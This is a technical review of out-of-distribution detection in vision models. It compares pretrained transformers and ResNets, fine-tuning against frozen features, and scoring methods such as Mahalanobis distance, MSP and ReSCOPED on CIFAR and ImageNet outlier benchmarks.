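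A two-dimensional plot of the features suggests why both pretraining and fine-tuning matter. In a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the class clusters overlap, and automobiles (a CIFAR-10 class) lie close to the known data. The pretrained ViT separates automobiles from sunflowers and turtles before any fine-tuning, but its Mahalanobis scores distinguish the automobiles only after fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) later measured the effect of fine-tuning on a similar transformer, whose AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 62.0% to 98.3% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

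On the same test, Fort and colleagues got 95.53% from the ViT-B/16 and 96.23% from a combined network, in which a ResNet-50 processes the image first and passes its feature maps to the transformer. The previous best was 85.6%, from *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (2020), which trains a classifier together with a model of how probable each feature vector is. The gap between the best fixed-data method and the pretrained transformer was therefore closer to 10 points than the 18 found by comparing with the 78.3% of Winkens and colleagues.

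Most of the improvement appeared without a distance-based score. MSP on the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 scored 91.89%, six points above the previous best, and Mahalanobis distance added less than four. The distance matters more at a strict threshold. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the combined network had to reject 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 pictures with Mahalanobis distance and 37.7% with MSP.

There was little to gain on far outliers such as house numbers, where the combined network scored 97.80%, slightly below the 98.2% that SSD+ had reached without pretraining. Photographs of places were harder, but the network's 93.95% was a large improvement on the 82% that Winkens and colleagues had reported. Fort and colleagues also found a clear improvement on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, using a different transformer.

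### The human estimate and the remaining errors

To get a rough idea of how well a person would do, Fort and colleagues sorted 3,780 pictures themselves, clicking on the ones that belonged to CIFAR-10. Their AUROC was 95.90%, almost the same as the network's with CIFAR-100 as the known data, but the two figures are not really comparable. The human task was easier because it required remembering ten classes instead of 100. On the matching test, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the network scored 98.5%. However, the person could only answer yes or no by clicking, which makes the AUROC just the average of the accuracies on the two datasets. A person who could also rank pictures by how unsure they were would probably have scored higher, and Fort and colleagues don't present their figure as the best a human could do.

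Some of the network's errors came from mislabeled images and overlapping classes. The CIFAR-10 images that looked most like the known CIFAR-100 data included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer", neither of which belongs in CIFAR-10. Next were vehicles near the boundary between classes, since CIFAR-10's automobiles and CIFAR-100's "bus" class both include many vans. A perfect score on this test would therefore require reproducing some labeling mistakes, so differences of a fraction of a point near the top mean little.

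### What the choice of architecture changes

Fort and colleagues repeated the procedure with other networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Two were ResNets from Big Transfer (BiT), one of them three times the usual width. Another was MLP-Mixer, which splits images into patches like a ViT but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention. The last column of the table swaps the datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. All figures are percentages.

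| Backbone | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 | 95.52 |
| BiT ResNet-101, triple width | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 | 94.55 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 | 97.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 | 98.42 |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B/16 | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 | 98.52 |

Every row uses the same pretraining dataset, so the dataset can't explain the differences between rows. ResNet-50 was pretrained on the same 14 million images, including any that resemble the test outliers, and still did worse than the best method trained on CIFAR-100 alone. Neither a large pretraining set nor overlap with the outliers is therefore enough by itself to beat that method.

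Classification accuracy doesn't explain the ranking either. The wide ResNet-101 classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the ViT-B/16 but was 5.4 points worse at detection with Mahalanobis distance. The distance alone doesn't explain this gap, because the gap is even larger with MSP, at 8.2 points, although *Mahalanobis++* reports that plain Mahalanobis distance gives very uneven results across ImageNet models.

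The rows differ in more than architecture. The ResNets and the ViT came from separate projects with their own training procedures, and the smaller ResNet has roughly 25 million weights, compared with the ViT's 86 million. A more serious problem is that no row shows a transformer or a mixer without pretraining. Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps these networks more than it helps ResNets, but showing this would require comparing each kind of network with and without pretraining.

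Such a comparison would be hard to interpret. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the ViT, found that transformers overfit more than ResNets when data is scarce. A ViT pretrained on 9 million pictures was a much worse classifier than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it was better. A ViT trained on only the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-100 would probably classify them poorly, and a low AUROC would be weak evidence about its value as a detector. A simple ablation may therefore not separate the benefit of the architecture from the benefit of the data.

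### Whether the labels matter

The ViT had learned from human labels during pretraining, so Fort and colleagues also tested one that hadn't. They took a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and got an AUROC of 88.78%. Its classification accuracy was 88.95%, against 90.95% for the supervised ViT. For a fairer comparison, they stopped fine-tuning another copy of the supervised ViT early, at 88.71% accuracy. That copy had an AUROC of 93.05%, and they attribute the 4.3-point difference to supervision during pretraining.

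This attribution assumes that the two networks learned from the same images. Fort and colleagues state that the DINO network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but this appears to be a mistake. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which released the network, describes pretraining on the 1,000-class ImageNet. The supervised ViT therefore had labels and about eleven times as many images, from a much wider range of categories. Either advantage could account for the 4.3 points.

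The DINO network may also have been badly fine-tuned. Caron and colleagues reached 91.7% accuracy when they fine-tuned the same kind of network on CIFAR-100, nearly three points more than Fort and colleagues did. A supervised ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same 1,000-class ImageNet reached 90.8%, so with equal data, pretraining without labels was slightly better for classification. Caron and colleagues did not test outlier detection, so their results don't allow the same comparison for AUROC. The DINO result does show that pretraining on 1.28 million unlabeled pictures was enough to beat the previous best AUROC of 85.6%.

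Li and colleagues provide a better test of labels, although that was not their aim. Their method, MOOD, pretrains a transformer by masked-image training on ImageNet-21K, trains it to predict the ImageNet-21K labels, and then fine-tunes it on the known classes. Their ablation suggests that masked-image training is not enough on its own, although they credit it for the result of 98.3% and call it "all you need" in their subtitle. The table gives AUROCs in percent with CIFAR-100 as the known data; LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

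| Training before CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images only | 83.7 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| Masked images, then ImageNet-21K labels | 98.3 | 96.5 | 96.3 |

Without the labels, MOOD does worse on CIFAR-10 than the best fixed-data method, and far worse than the 93.5% that Li and colleagues measured for a transformer pretrained on labels alone. The labeled stage adds 14.6 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.8 on house numbers. The comparison is imperfect because this stage also adds training time, but both rows use pictures from the same dataset.

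It is less clear why labels help so much with near outliers. Learning 21,000 categories could teach a network to notice finer differences in general. It could also teach the network the outlier classes themselves, since ImageNet-21K has categories much like those of CIFAR-10. When the known data was a single class from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, Li and colleagues skipped the labeled stage because it would have included the labels of the outliers, but they did not skip it for CIFAR. The makers of the ViT had removed copies of the CIFAR test pictures from their pretraining data, but other pictures of the same kinds of object remained.

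### OODformer and a closer match between architectures

In *OODformer*, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) obtained nearly the same result as Fort and colleagues did that year. They also fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 and used Mahalanobis distance, and reached 96.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Unlike Fort and colleagues, they randomly altered the training images during fine-tuning, so the result does not depend on omitting this step. Their algorithm also specifies a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a shared one. The two versions of the method still scored within a point of each other, which makes the basic result hard to doubt.

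Their comparison with ResNets is more useful than Fort and colleagues' because the networks are better matched. It includes DeiT, a version of the ViT that relies on heavy augmentation of the training images and needs only the 1,000-class ImageNet. DeiT-S has 22 million weights, about as many as a ResNet-50. Here the known classes come from CIFAR-10 and the outliers from CIFAR-100, and all figures are percentages.

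| Backbone | Pretraining data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 95.4 | 87.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 97.1 | 89.9 |
| DeiT-Ti | ImageNet | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 98.6 | 98.6 |

DeiT-S beats the pretrained ResNet-50 by 6.7 points, although the two models have the same pretraining dataset, similar size and similar accuracy. Pretraining improved the ResNet-50 by only 2.4 points, and part of that gain may come from enlarging the images to the size used in pretraining. ViT-B/16 has four times the weights of DeiT-S and was pretrained on eleven times as many images, but it scores only two points higher. On this easier version of the test, the architecture and its training procedure seem to matter more than the size of the pretraining set. Koner and colleagues ran this comparison in only one direction, so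 we don't know whether the same holds with CIFAR-100 as the known data.

They attribute the transformer's advantage to its attention layers, which can relate any part of a picture to any other. However, MLP-Mixer has no attention layers and detects outliers almost as well as the ViT, which is evidence against attention itself being the cause. MLP-Mixer does relate distant patches to one another, so the more general idea that combining information from the whole picture early on helps could still be right.

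Pretraining also made less difference when the known data was a single class. With one CIFAR-10 class known and the other nine as outliers, OODformer averaged 95.7%, while CSI had reached 94.3% with a small ResNet and no external images. CSI was slightly ahead on automobiles and dogs.

A later comparison reports a much larger gap between architectures, probably because of an error. Jouet, Duhart and colleagues (2023), in *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection*, fine-tuned both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as the novel data. With Mahalanobis distance, a large ViT reached an AUROC of 96.94% and a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 2.51%. They attribute the ResNet's result to the features of convolutional networks, but useless features would give about 50%. An AUROC of 2.51% means that the score separated the two datasets almost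 perfectly in the wrong direction, most likely because of a reversed sign. Correcting the sign would give 97.49%, which is higher than the ViT's result. The MSP results don't have this problem, and there the ViT did better, with 93.99% against the ResNet's 84.81%.

### Hints about the outliers

Fort and colleagues went on to give the detector some information about the outliers, which raised their scores further. In few-shot outlier exposure, they trained a linear classifier on the transformer's features with 110 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each CIFAR-10 class. A picture counts as familiar to the extent that the classifier assigns it to the first 100:

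$$p(\text{known}\mid x)=\sum_{c=1}^{100} p(y=c\mid x)$$

Training with one picture from each of the ten outlier classes raised AUROC from 96.23% to 98.70%, with each picture repeated 500 times to match the 500 pictures of every known class. Ten pictures per class gave 99.46%. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the same network reached 88.73% with one picture per class and 95.73% with ten. The pretrained features evidently group the CIFAR-10 classes so well that a single example can locate a class.

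These scores come from an easier task than the earlier ones. The test outliers belong to the same ten classes as the examples, so the task is ordinary classification with ten more classes. A detector in use has to deal with objects that nobody anticipated, and an example of a truck is little help in recognizing a jellyfish as unfamiliar. A fairer test would provide examples of some outlier classes and measure detection on others. Fort and colleagues point out that the procedure does have a practical use, since operators who find a new kind of outlier can add it as an example and catch similar ones later.

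Li and colleagues object that giving a detector examples of the outliers defeats the purpose, and report that MOOD does better without them. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, MOOD does score narrowly higher, at 99.41% against the 99.29% that Fort and colleagues got with ten pictures per outlier class. In the harder direction, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, MOOD's 98.3% is below the score Fort and colleagues got with one picture per outlier class.

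CLIP allows a weaker hint, the names of the outlier classes. Fort and colleagues compared each picture's embedding with the embeddings of the 100 CIFAR-100 and 10 CIFAR-10 class names, turned the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and again added up the probabilities of the known classes. They used no training pictures from either dataset. With only the CIFAR-100 names, AUROC was 69.49%. Adding the CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.68%. When the outliers were house numbers, adding the word "number" raised it from 93.05% to 99.67%.

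With both lists of names, AUROC is 94.68% whichever dataset counts as known, because swapping the lists only reverses the score. Real novelty detection is not symmetrical, as the large differences between the two CIFAR directions show. The improvement from adding outlier names came from knowing what the outliers would be. When Fort and colleagues replaced those names with "the opposite of" followed by each CIFAR-100 name, which requires no such knowledge, AUROC fell to 61.37%, lower than with no outlier labels at all.

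### How the figures have held up

The 96% result has held up, and MOOD has since exceeded it with 98.3%. Many recent papers still report much lower scores on the same pair of datasets because they use a different backbone. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) lists 77.75% for the relative Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 without large-scale pretraining. This is the standard network for CIFAR in the OpenOOD benchmark, and *MahaVar* (2026) still uses OpenOOD's ResNet-18 models for its CIFAR tests. A common backbone allows scoring methods to be compared, but reaching 82% on it with a new method would not show whether pretrained transformers have been overtaken.

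The recipe measures only the features from the end of the network, but recent work also uses those from earlier layers. In *Representation Trajectories Matter*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tracked how each picture's features change from layer to layer in 38 pretrained networks with frozen weights. They trained a small model on known data to predict each step, and treated large prediction errors as a further sign of an outlier. Adding this signal to a length-normalized Mahalanobis score lowered FPR95 for every network with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known data. Two pictures can have similar final features but quite different intermediate ones, and a distance computed only on the final features misses this difference.

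## Frozen pretrained features used without fine-tuning

Fort and colleagues used the CIFAR-100 labels twice, first to fine-tune the transformer and then to fit a mean for each class. But many collections of ordinary images have no class labels, and fine-tuning would require anyone who already runs a large backbone for other purposes to keep a second copy just for detection. Frozen features are also cleaner evidence about pretraining, because no later training has changed them.

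### Nearest neighbors on ImageNet features

Frozen pretrained features were used for novelty detection before the 2021 transformer results, but rarely. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) fitted a Gaussian to features from ImageNet networks and found only a few earlier attempts to use such features to decide whether a whole image was anomalous. Most researchers instead trained a new network on the normal images alone, often to predict rotations.

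*Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) tested a simple method that takes a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet labels, leaves its weights unchanged, and scores each picture by its average squared distance to its nearest neighbors among the known pictures. Two neighbors usually worked best. With one CIFAR-10 class known and the other nine as outliers, the mean AUROC was 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for the rotation-and-shift network of Hendrycks and colleagues. Airplanes accounted for two thirds of that lead (93.9% against 77.5%), and the rotation network was slightly ahead on birds, horses and ships. CSI reached 94.3% in the same year without any outside pictures, so on CIFAR-10 the frozen ResNet was convenient but not the best method available.

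Its advantage was much clearer with few training pictures. On a dataset of flower species with ten training pictures per species, it scored 93.9% and the rotation network 65.9%. Nearest-neighbor comparison can work with ten pictures, which are far too few to train a network.

The one-class test is fairly easy because the known pictures are all alike and most of the outliers are very different from them. Bergman and colleagues also ran the reverse test, treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as known, but unlabeled, and the tenth as the outlier. The mean AUROC fell to 71.7%, which was still ten points better than an earlier rotation method but poor for features that had separated single classes so well. When the known data covers nine kinds of object, the features of an unfamiliar animal are likely to be close to those of a familiar one.

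Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, asked whether further training on the known class would improve the frozen features. Without labels or outliers there is nothing to classify, so they trained the network $\psi$ to pull all known pictures towards a fixed center $c$:

$$L=\sum_{x}\lVert \psi(x)-c\rVert^2$$

The network can reduce this loss to zero by mapping every image to $c$, including outliers, which would make the detector useless. Reiss and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. One remedy is to stop training early, and another is elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the original ImageNet task. The table gives mean AUROCs in percent for one-class detection with nearest neighbors.

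| Known class from | Frozen | Early stopping | Elastic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad groups) | 94.1 | 94.8 | 94.1 |
| Cats and dogs | 96.0 | 91.9 | 97.3 |

Adaptation helped on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on CIFAR-100. On cats and dogs, early stopping left the features worse than before.

Pretraining helps distance-based detectors, which benefit from general features, but it can hurt detectors that rely on the network failing on unfamiliar objects. When Reiss and colleagues started the rotation method from ImageNet weights, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. That method relies on the network failing to predict the rotation of unfamiliar objects, and a pretrained network predicts rotation better for all objects.

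### Accuracy and detection across 25 backbones

Bergman and colleagues used one family of networks and one pretraining dataset. Adaloglou and colleagues later compared 25 frozen backbones on four tests: CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the reverse, ImageNet against ImageNet-O, and ImageNet against NINCO. NINCO contains 5,879 pictures from 64 classes, and its makers checked by eye that none of them shows an ImageNet class. The detector scored each picture by its cosine similarity to the most similar training picture (1-NN) and used no labels.

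The backbones that classified the known data well also tended to detect outliers well. For the CLIP models, a linear fit between classification accuracy and AUROC had an R² above 0.92 on all four tests. On the CIFAR tests, Adaloglou and colleagues found a weaker relationship for models pretrained on ImageNet (R² of 0.82, against 0.95 for CLIP).

This correlation arises partly because accuracy was measured by a vote of the 20 nearest training pictures, so both measures depend on whether pictures of the same kind lie close together in the same feature space. The correlation helps in choosing a CLIP model, but it isn't enough to tell which differences between the models matter, because they differ in size, architecture and pretraining data all at once.

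A second comparison used only ViT-B/16 backbones, pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K, the 400 million pairs of the original CLIP or the 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B. Their ranking did not follow the number of pretraining images, which suggests that detection does not depend mainly on that number. The ranking also changed with the direction of the CIFAR test. Adaloglou and colleagues suggest that a ViT-B is too small to make full use of 2 billion pairs. That is plausible, but it means that adding data helps only if the model is large enough.

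Two of these backbones were pretrained on the same ImageNet images, one with labels and one with DINO, which uses none. DINO did better in both CIFAR directions, so labels gave no advantage in this comparison with the same images and frozen weights. When Fort and colleagues fine-tuned two transformers, the supervised one did better, but it had been pretrained on about eleven times as many images.

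### What labels add to frozen CLIP features

The largest CLIP model in the study, ViT-G, has 1.8 billion weights and was trained on LAION-2B. Its results depend heavily on which novelty score is used. Pseudo-label probing trains a linear layer on labels from CLIP instead of human labels. CLIP labels each training image with the class name whose text embedding matches it best. All figures in the table are AUROCs in percent.

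| Score on frozen CLIP ViT-G | Needs | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, k-means clusters | Pictures | 72.8 | 89.5 | 80.7 |
| 1-NN | Pictures | 87.6 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Labels | 73.1 | 91.1 | 81.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Labels | 96.3 | 98.8 | 89.3 |
| Pseudo-label probing, then relative Mahalanobis | Class names | 97.1 | 98.3 | 88.4 |
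| Linear probing, then relative Mahalanobis | Labels | 97.3 | 98.8 | 89.5 |

With frozen CLIP features, ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached only 73.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, less than the 77.1% that Winkens and colleagues got from plain MSP without any pretraining. Relative Mahalanobis distance reached 96.3% on the same features because of their geometry. Testing only the ordinary distance would have made these features look useless for detecting near outliers.

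Labels alone don't explain the difference, since both distances use them. Replacing k-means clusters with the true classes raised the ordinary distance's score by only 0.3 points, and 1-NN did far better without labels. But every method that scored above 90% in that column used labels or class names. For this backbone, the best of those methods scored almost nine points higher than the best method that used neither, although class names alone worked as well as 50,000 labeled images.

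None of these figures covers deliberate attacks. Adaloglou and colleagues reduced the AUROC of 1-NN on CLIP ViT-G from 87.6% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing, by making barely visible changes to CIFAR-10 images.

### Probing against fine-tuning

When labels are available, the pretrained backbone can be linearly probed or fine-tuned. Adaloglou and colleagues compared the two methods on three backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For most of these results they used the energy score, $\log\sum_c e^{a_c}$, which tends to be higher for known data. Here $a_c$ is the classifier's output for class $c$ before the softmax. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, with linear probing first and fine-tuning second. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

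| Backbone | ImageNet against NINCO | ImageNet against ImageNet-O | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 95.4 / 88.8 | 94.9 / 85.8 | 93.0 / 91.3 | 98.0 / 96.3 |
| ViT-L | 95.2 / 91.3 | 95.3 / 92.1 | 89.8 / 97.9 | 94.3 / 98.5 |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B | 95.9 / 92.9 | 95.8 / 92.1 | 89.2 / 96.2 | 96.6 / 98.5 |

With ImageNet as the known data, fine-tuning made every backbone 3 to 9 points worse. On CIFAR, it improved both transformers by up to 8 points and made ConvNeXt slightly worse. Fort and colleagues' conclusion that near-outlier detection needs fine-tuning therefore holds for their datasets and their kind of network, but not in general. The CIFAR results are less reliable than the others because the fine-tuned networks there used Mahalanobis distance, so some of the difference may come from the score.

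The split may be partly due to how well pretraining had already covered the known classes. ImageNet-21K includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so these networks had learned the known classes before any fine-tuning. Further training on those classes had little to add and could erase distinctions among the other 20,000 or so categories. ImageNet-O's pictures come from those other categories, so the frozen networks had also been trained on labels for the outliers. Their scores of about 95% on that test are therefore poor evidence that they can recognize novelty.

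Fine-tuning also harmed a backbone that had never learned any labels, so forgetting the outliers' labels can't be the whole explanation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a frozen DINOv2 ViT-B with the kNN score. ImageNet was the known data, and the outliers were plants, textures and two collections of scenes. The average FPR95 was 29.27%, compared with 54.23% for SigLIP, a CLIP-style model of the same size. Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four outlier sets.

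More careful fine-tuning did help. Zhao and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes into groups of similar ones and gave each group its own copy of the network's last block. They also trained on blended images, with gentler blending for classes the network already recognized well. Together these changes lowered the average FPR95 from 29.27% to 17.01%. The damage from ordinary fine-tuning can therefore be avoided, but it is still hard to improve on a good frozen backbone.

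The CLIP models gave a similar result. For CLIP ViT-H, Adaloglou and colleagues found an average AUROC of 93.4% with probing and 86.1% with fine-tuning over five outlier sets for ImageNet. They scored the probed model with energy and the fine-tuned one with MSP, which favors probing somewhat. For ViT-G, which has nearly three times as many weights, switching a probed model from MSP to energy added 1.3 points on NINCO. If the choice of score matters about as much for ViT-H, it explains only a small part of the 5.9-point difference between probing and fine-tuning that model on NINCO. The advantage of probing depends on model size, however. With the much smaller CLIP ViT-B, fine-tuning reached 80.9% on NINCO and probing 79.2%.

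### Two label-free detectors on DINOv3

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, went further and used neither fine-tuning nor labels. Most of their vision results use three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They compared two very different detectors to see whether the features or the detector mattered more.

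The first was the label-free Mahalanobis distance, which describes the known data as a single ellipsoid and ignores any finer structure.

The second, ReSCOPED, looks at the density of the known data close to the new picture. It trains a small diffusion model on the features, which means adding random noise to them and teaching a network to remove it. From this the network learns the score function $s(z)=\nabla_z \log p(z)$, which points in the direction where known data becomes denser most quickly. ReSCOPED then divides the squared length of this vector by a measure of how sharply the density curves:

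$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)=-z$ and the denominator of this ratio is $d$, so $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. In 100 dimensions, nearly all random points have a squared length near 100, so $T$ is about 1. A point twice as far out has $T=4$, and the mean has $T=0$. Both values are untypical, because random points almost never land that far out or at the mean, even though the density is highest at the mean. ReSCOPED records which values of $T$ are common among the known pictures and flags a new picture if its value is unusually high or low. Under Mahalanobis distance, a point at the mean would count as the most familiar.

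The diffusion model has about 8 million weights and trains in two minutes on one graphics processor. Barkley and colleagues chose its noise level once, using house numbers and a dataset of celebrity faces, and kept it for every test. On the smaller datasets, they first reduced all pictures to 32 by 32 pixels so that neither detector could tell the datasets apart by resolution. ImageNet-200, the known data in the harder tests, is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with Mahalanobis first and ReSCOPED second.

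| DINOv3 backbone | Weights | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 86.4 / 86.4 | 71.4 / 61.7 | 70.0 / 61.2 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 92.3 / 91.9 | 79.5 / 82.9 | 80.0 / 83.8 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 97.0 / 96.9 | 86.5 / 85.5 | 90.8 / 91.0 |

Both detectors improved greatly with backbone size. Mahalanobis distance gained almost 11 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and almost 21 on NINCO. But with CIFAR-10 as the known data, it detected house numbers slightly less well as the backbone grew (99.7%, 99.0% and 98.3%).

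In the harder direction, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with the frozen ViT-L, slightly below the 96.2% that Fort and colleagues got by fine-tuning a smaller model with labels. Barkley and colleagues fairly call this a close match, but their backbone has more than three times as many weights as a ViT-B/16 and was trained on over a hundred times as many images. Skipping fine-tuning now lowers the score much less than it did in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where a frozen transformer scored only 62.0%.

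On ImageNet-200, the gap between the two detectors, averaged over both outlier sets, shrank from 9.3 points with ViT-S to 3.7 with ViT-B and 0.5 with ViT-L. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as backbones get larger. They found the same pattern in text, using a set of requests to a virtual assistant. As the frozen Qwen3 language model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights, the score for label-free Mahalanobis distance rose from 85.6% to 90.3%, and ReSCOPED scored within a point of it at each size.

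Agreement between the detectors seems to depend on the family of backbones at least as much as on their size or quality. CLIP ViT-G is about six times as large as the DINOv3 ViT-L, yet two Mahalanobis scores on its features differ by 23 points. With the smallest DINOv3 model, the detectors agreed on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 even though both scored only 86.4%. On the same test, DINOv2 ViT-B had a higher Mahalanobis score than DINOv3 ViT-B (95.2% compared with 92.3%) but a much larger gap between the detectors (5.8 points compared with 0.4).

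That last comparison also bears on the amount of data, because DINOv3 was trained on a dataset about ten times as large as DINOv2's (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*). At ViT-B size, DINOv3 was no better at detecting CIFAR-100 pictures, but on house numbers the score with Mahalanobis distance rose from 82.9% with DINOv2 to 99.0% with DINOv3. The training recipe changed too, so the extra data may not be responsible for either result.

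### Model size with the pretraining data held fixed

Comparing the three DINOv3 models allows a cleaner inference than comparing generations. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1.7 billion that cover visual concepts evenly. They added web images resembling those in chosen reference datasets, and some complete public datasets. They used this collection to train one model with 6.7 billion weights. The smaller models each learned to reproduce the large model's outputs, with the same objective and training schedule.

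ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L were therefore pretrained on the same images with the same teacher, so the amount of data and any overlap with the test outliers are the same for all three. Differences in data or overlap can't explain why the AUROC on NINCO rose from 70.0% to 90.8%. The larger networks must have made better use of the same training material.

Larger networks also did better in older studies. Bergman and colleagues found that nearest-neighbor detection worked better with 101- and 152-layer ResNets than with a 50-layer one, all trained on ImageNet. Among the networks Fort and colleagues fine-tuned, a larger ResNet beat a smaller one with the same ImageNet-21K pretraining by more than eight points.

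Although the overlap is the same for all three models, each learned from a teacher that had trained on pictures of the outliers. The public datasets in the DINOv3 collection include ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class version, and ImageNet-22k, the full collection, which contains the SSB-hard categories. This allows a serious objection to the argument from size, because models with equal exposure may not retain equal amounts. A network with 300 million weights can hold more detail about thousands of categories than one with 21 million. The larger model may therefore do better because it retains more about the outliers, in which case overlap would still be the source of the gain.

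The two ImageNet-200 tests offer a rough check on whether the improvement came from retention of the outliers. If it did, the gain from ViT-S to ViT-L should be larger on SSB-hard, whose categories were certainly in the pretraining data, than on NINCO, which is not among the datasets that Siméoni and colleagues name. The gain was smaller on SSB-hard, at 15.1 points against 20.8 on NINCO with Mahalanobis distance and 23.8 against 29.8 with ReSCOPED. This is only modest evidence against the objection, because 1.7 billion web pictures surely include many objects like those in NINCO, and SSB-hard may be harder for unrelated reasons.

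Retention could also make any outlier easier to detect by tightening the clusters of known classes. One in ten training batches for the large DINOv3 model came from ImageNet-1k alone, which includes every class in ImageNet-200. A larger student may have kept more of this repeated material and so grouped the known classes more tightly. CIFAR-10 did not get its own batches, and its gain from ViT-S to ViT-L was 10.6 points, about half the gain on NINCO. But CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 started from a much higher score and had less room to improve.

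The feature vectors also differ in size, with 384 numbers in ViT-S and 1,024 in ViT-L. Some of the improvement might come from the extra dimensions, which give an outlier more ways to differ from normal data. Barkley and colleagues did not test this, which they could have done by compressing the larger vectors to 384 numbers before measuring distances.

Because the pretraining data is fixed, differences in exposure can't explain the gain, but it could still come from a general ability to tell objects apart or from particular knowledge of the outlier categories. A student that copies its teacher more faithfully acquires more of both. Separating them would require retraining the teacher and its students without the SSB-hard categories. If ViT-L still beat ViT-S by about 15 points after retraining, knowledge of those categories could not be the reason.

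## Comparisons across hundreds of released models

Unlike the three sizes of DINOv3, most released models differ in data, supervision, training recipe and size at once. Testing more models doesn't isolate the effect of each difference if the differences always occur together. For example, if every CLIP model in a survey was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images and every supervised model on 14 million labeled ones, comparing fifty of each can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of dataset size any better than comparing one of each.

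In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) criticize earlier surveys that reported better outlier detection from more accurate classifiers, because the models compared also differed in architecture and size. The CLIP models for which Adaloglou and colleagues found a close correlation differed in the same ways. A survey can still show that a factor is not sufficient for better detection, for instance when a model with more training data and higher accuracy detects outliers worse. Some collections of released models come from planned experiments that vary only a few settings at a time, and these allow firmer conclusions.

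### Known objects in the outlier sets

A survey also needs a trustworthy test set, and most of the common outlier sets for ImageNet were seriously contaminated with objects from ImageNet's own classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of eleven outlier sets for objects from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. The share of images containing one was 59.5% in Places (scene photographs), 57.0% in Species (wildlife photographs), 41.6% in SSB-hard and 20.2% in ImageNet-O. Only two of the eleven sets were below 5%.

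Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a known class, as the Places category "hayfield" does with the ImageNet class "hay". Other times a known object appears in the image by chance, such as a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra in a picture that a texture dataset labels "striped".

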